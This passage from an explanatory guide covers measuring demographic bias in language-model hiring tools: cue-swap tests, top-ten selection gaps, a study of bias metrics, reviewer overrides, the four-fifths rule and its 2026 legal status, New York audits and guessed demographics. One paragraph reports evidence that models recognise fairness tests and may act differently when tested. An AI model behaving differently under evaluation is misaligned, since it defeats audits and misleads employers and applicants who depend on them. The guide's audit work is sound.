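Stating a group can also have a different effect from suggesting it. In Rozado's test, removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced women's share of favourable choices from 56.4% to 54.1%. Most models that Castleman and colleagues tested were less likely to treat equal candidates as equal when awards or memberships stated the group than when only names suggested it.

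An SPD from a cue-swap test applies to a particular model, cue, question and set of texts, so these studies don't give a single figure for bias in language models. An employer should make sure all four match its own use.

### Effects that a swap leaves out

A cue-swap test holds the rest of the file constant, so it can't measure the effect of real differences between applicants. If a model penalises career breaks and women have more of them, swapping names on the same résumé will show no gap, even though the model will select fewer women in practice. Whether that is unfair depends on whether career breaks matter for the job. The COMPAS result shows how large the gap missed by a cue-swap test can be.

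A test on names also doesn't cover the other ways a file can indicate a group. Chen and Xiao removed names and kept the languages identical, but models still identified the intended background from the remaining text 75.7% of the time. They always succeeded when the clues were obvious, and their success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the clues were faintest. An employer therefore can't assume that deleting names hides the group. But a model that recognises a background doesn't necessarily act on it, and Chen and Xiao found only tiny differences in the scores the models gave.

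A name can also suggest more than the auditor intends. Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their test and found that perceived social class varied with race. The test therefore measures the combined effect of everything the name suggests. Using several names per group and matching them for perceived class would help separate race from class, though probably not completely.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in normal use. For single applications, the type used in the yes-or-no test, the evidence of suspicion depends on how the question was asked. When Vohra and Ravikiran let the models describe the purpose in their own words, none mentioned fairness. When the models chose from a list of purposes, the share of answers naming a fairness test ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list itself may have prompted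 this choice, since the models also made it for 74% of disguised sets that contained no demographic contrast. An organisation could reduce the risk by inserting swapped copies of real files into its normal workload at different times, but it still couldn't be sure that the model treated them as ordinary cases.

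## From model labels to decisions about people

The résumé model puts 200 of 400 applicants on its shortlist, but the employer may have only 20 interview slots. If it draws lots among the shortlisted, it will interview about 9 of the 200 people in the comparison group and 11 of the 200 in the reference group. SPD for interviews is then 0.045 − 0.055 = −0.01, a tenth of the SPD for the model's labels, although the ratio of the two rates is still 0.82. If the employer instead interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants, SPD could be anywhere from −0.10 to +0.10, because the labels don't show how the shortlisted applicants rank.

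### Ten places for 200 candidates

Suppose a model scores 100 candidates from each group and labels everyone with at least 60 points "suitable". The employer has ten places and fills them with the highest scorers.

| | Comparison | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scoring 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Candidates scoring 70 | 48 | 42 |
| Candidates scoring 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average score | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| Labelled "suitable" | 50 | 50 |
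| In the top ten | 2 | 8 |

The average scores differ by only 1.2 points, and SPD for "suitable" is zero. But eight of the ten places go to the reference group, so SPD for the places is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. With only ten places, SPD can't go below −0.10. A candidate from the comparison group is a quarter as likely to get a place as one from the reference group.

The averages don't show this because they depend mostly on the 190 people who don't get a place. With 100 places, the employer would take everyone who scored 70 or more, and the gap would disappear. An auditor who knows the number of places can treat "in the top ten" as the favourable label and compute SPD from that. The auditor has to rank candidates separately for each job, since they compete only with others who applied for it.

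### A test of whether average gaps predict who is chosen

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) studied this problem in ten open-weight models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. They presented the work at the Insights workshop on negative results in language processing.

In the main task, the models judged whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs, such as financial analyst. The score was the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No". GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés per job, of high, medium or low quality, and the researchers added names typical of eight groups (men and women who were White, Black, Asian or Hispanic). Each simulated pool had one candidate from each group, and the one to five candidates with the highest scores were selected. After 1,800 rounds, the researchers subtracted White men's selection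 rate from each other group's to get the SPD, with White men as the reference group. In a second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten places in Asia.

The researchers then checked how well several measures of the scores predicted the gap in selections. The table shows the correlations when there was one place to fill. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of 1.

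| Measure of the scores | Résumés | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Earthmover distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The second and third measures compare the groups' whole score distributions and have no sign, so the researchers compared them with the absolute gap. For résumés, the difference in averages was almost useless, since its correlation with the gap stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of places rose to five. When the researchers ranked the ten models by fairness, all three measures often placed more biased models ahead of less biased ones.

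The shape of the score distributions may explain why averages worked for essays but not for résumés. Most résumé scores were bunched together, with a long tail of very low ones. A few very low scores can shift a group's average a lot without changing who ranks first.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. Across all pairs of one comparison candidate and one reference candidate, it is the share in which the comparison candidate scores higher minus the share in which the reference candidate does. It predicts selections well partly because the correlation and the selections both depend only on the order of the same scores.

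The pairwise measure can still miss a gap when places are scarce, because it gives pairs near the bottom of the ranking as much weight as pairs near the top. Among the 200 candidates above, the comparison candidate scores higher in 2,584 of the 10,000 pairs and the reference candidate in 2,884, so the measure is only −0.03. One in twenty of these candidates gets a place, compared with at least one in eight in the experiment. If the number of places is known, it is safer to simulate the selection and compute SPD directly.

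The study is evidence against average scores, not against SPD, because SPD was the outcome that the averages failed to predict. It didn't test whether SPD on yes-or-no labels would have predicted that outcome better.

### When people overrule the model

In many organisations, the model only makes a recommendation. Let *s* be the share of a group that the model recommends, *u* the share of recommended people whom the reviewers accept, and *v* the share of the others whom they accept anyway. The group's final selection rate is

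*s u* + (1 − *s*) *v*

If *u* and *v* are the same for both groups, the final SPD is (*u* − *v*) times the SPD of the labels. Reviewers who treat the groups alike therefore never widen the gap, and they shrink it whenever they overrule the model. If they treat the groups differently, the gap can grow or shrink, as the résumé example shows.

| What the reviewers do | Comparison | Reference | SPD |
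|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Accept 80% of recommended people and 10% of others | 0.415 | 0.485 | −0.07 |
| The same, but accept only 70% of recommended people in the comparison group | 0.37 | 0.485 | −0.115 |
| The same as the second row, but accept 20% of the others in the comparison group | 0.47 | 0.485 | −0.015 |

Human review therefore does not guarantee a smaller gap. Cyberey and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a model when the subject was unfamiliar and the task seemed objective. They also cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and made racial disparities worse.

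### The four-fifths rule

As a rule of thumb for gaps in employment outcomes, US agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and generally treat a ratio below four fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

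The legal idea behind it, disparate-impact liability, is older. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even without intent to discriminate.

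Because the rule uses a ratio, it can rank two gaps in the opposite order from SPD. The résumé model passes with a ratio of 0.82 and an SPD of −0.10, while the top-ten selection fails with a ratio of 0.25 and an SPD of −0.06.

With few places, chance alone often produces a failure. If 100 people from each group compete for ten places, only a five-five split passes, because a four-six split gives a ratio of 0.67. A lottery would produce an even split only about 25% of the time. The guidelines allow for this by discounting large differences that rest on small numbers. They also allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

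A hiring tool can fail the rule and still be legal. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

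Satisfying the rule doesn't make a tool legal either. Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that rejects one applicant because of her race breaks the law whatever its selection rates are. Satisfying the rule also doesn't establish that a tool is fair, and neither does an SPD of zero.

### The rule's standing in late 2026

Federal agencies are abandoning the guidelines, but the law they rest on hasn't changed. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's objection to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ.

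On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines, though still in effect, were unconstitutional. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, typically with a study showing that it predicts or represents job performance. The office mainly objected that employers can be liable for unequal results without any likely intent to discriminate, which pushes them to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It said an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

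Other agencies then acted on their own rules:

- OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Labor Department published a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) that rescinds its regulations under an older executive order on federal contractors. HR Daily Advisor reports that these were the department's only regulations containing the guidelines, and gives October 26 as the effective date.

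The EEOC plans to rescind its own version. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the EEOC's guidelines are still formally in effect in early December 2026.

Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't end disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote the three-step test into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether courts will keep treating the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. The June opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, which is the subject of *Mobley v. Workday*, a prominent lawsuit about algorithmic screening.

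For an employer that computes SPD, the dispute mainly concerns how it may use the result. The opinion accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, so it doesn't treat measuring a gap as wrong. Changing decisions to close the gap is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Lowering a model's cut-off for one group could raise a similar problem. Removing a requirement that doesn't predict performance is easier to defend, because the employer has a reason to remove it regardless of its effect on the groups.

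### What New York's audits disclose

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. As Barach notes, the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the published summary gives two groups' selection rates, a reader can subtract them to get SPD. If it gives only a group's impact ratio *i* and the highest rate *h*, that group's SPD relative to the highest-rate group is *h*(*i* − 1). For example, a ratio of 0.70 with a highest rate of 0.30 gives an SPD of −0.09. The reader needs *h* because the same ratio can correspond to very different SPDs.

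The group with the highest rate can also change from one audit to the next, so someone tracking SPD over several years should choose one reference group and subtract its rate every time.

Even a correctly computed SPD may not describe who gets hired. The city's rules define selection as either moving forward in the hiring process or receiving a classification from the tool, so the published rate can measure how often the model assigns a label. For tools that produce scores, the rules use the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example with ten places, half of each group scores above the median, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 1, although the ratio for the top ten is 0.25. An employer that interviews only a few people also needs the gap at its own cut-off.

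### When the groups are guesses

An employer with no record of applicants' race or sex may guess it from names or addresses. Suppose two groups of 100 people have true selection rates of 0.30 and 0.50, and the employer mistakenly assigns 20 people from each group to the other. These errors are unrelated to who was selected.

| Guessed group | Correctly placed | Wrongly placed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
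| Comparison | 80 people, 24 selected | 20 people, 10 selected | 34/100 = 0.34 |
| Reference | 80 people, 40 selected | 20 people, 6 selected | 46/100 = 0.46 |

The measured SPD is −0.12, although the true value is −0.20. In general, if *A* is the share of the guessed comparison group that really belongs to it, and *B* is the same share for the reference group, then

**measured SPD = (*A* + *B* − 1) × true SPD**

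Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It can be much lower when one group is small, even if the guesses are usually right. Suppose there are 100 people in the comparison group and 900 in the reference group, and the guesses are right for 90% of each group. The guessed comparison group then contains 90 people who belong there and 90 who don't, so *A* is only 0.5. *B* is about 0.99, so the measured SPD is less than half the true one.

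Pipal and colleagues found this kind of shrinkage on real records in their voter study. An auditor who knows the true group for a sample of applicants can estimate *A* and *B*, then divide the measured difference by the multiplier.

That correction works only if the errors are unrelated to selection within each true group. Guesses from addresses can easily break this condition. Suppose the same 40 people are misplaced because of where they live. The 20 from the comparison group live in richer areas and 10 of them are selected, while the 20 from the reference group live in poorer areas and only 6 are selected. The true rates are still 0.30 and 0.50, so the true SPD is −0.20. But the guessed comparison group now has 20 + 6 = 26 selections and the guessed reference group has 44 + 10 = 54, so the measured SPD is −0.28. The measured gap is too large because it mixes the effect of group with the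 effect of neighbourhood.

### Monitoring decisions in use

Monitoring measures what a test has to assume, such as who applies, how many places there are and how often reviewers follow the model. If an organisation records the model's label, the reviewer's decision and the final outcome for each applicant, it can compute SPD at every stage. In the third row of the reviewer table, SPD would be −0.10 after the model and −0.115 after the reviewers, so fixing the model alone wouldn't close the gap. Monitoring can also reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as a penalty for career breaks or a change that follows a model update.

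Live records are less useful than a cue-swap test for finding causes. They also seldom include true labels for rejected applicants, so an auditor can't calculate error rates from them as they could from a labelled test set. Live records also accumulate slowly. For the 20 interviews at the start of this section, the 95% margin for SPD is about ±0.04, four times the expected gap of 0.01. In a test, the auditor can use as many files as resources allow, including files from groups that rarely apply, and can find a problem before the model has rejected anyone.

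Rerunning real decisions with the group information changed combines the two. Barach did this with a simple classifier, setting group membership and closely related details to the values of the favoured group and measuring how far each score moved. Reviewing 5% of decisions, chosen by how far their scores moved, found 55% of the people who had been denied a favourable decision because of the group information, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

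An earlier version of the method instead flagged decisions where group information made up a large share of the score's explanation. On the census records, this did worse than chance at finding changed decisions because it ignored the cut-off. Losing five points can change the decision for someone just above the cut-off, but not for someone already twenty points below it.

Correcting the flagged decisions raised the selection-rate ratio substantially, but not to 0.8. Features that Barach had classed as merit, such as education and weekly hours in the census data, still carried information about group membership. The rerun had left these features unchanged, so it couldn't detect their effect.
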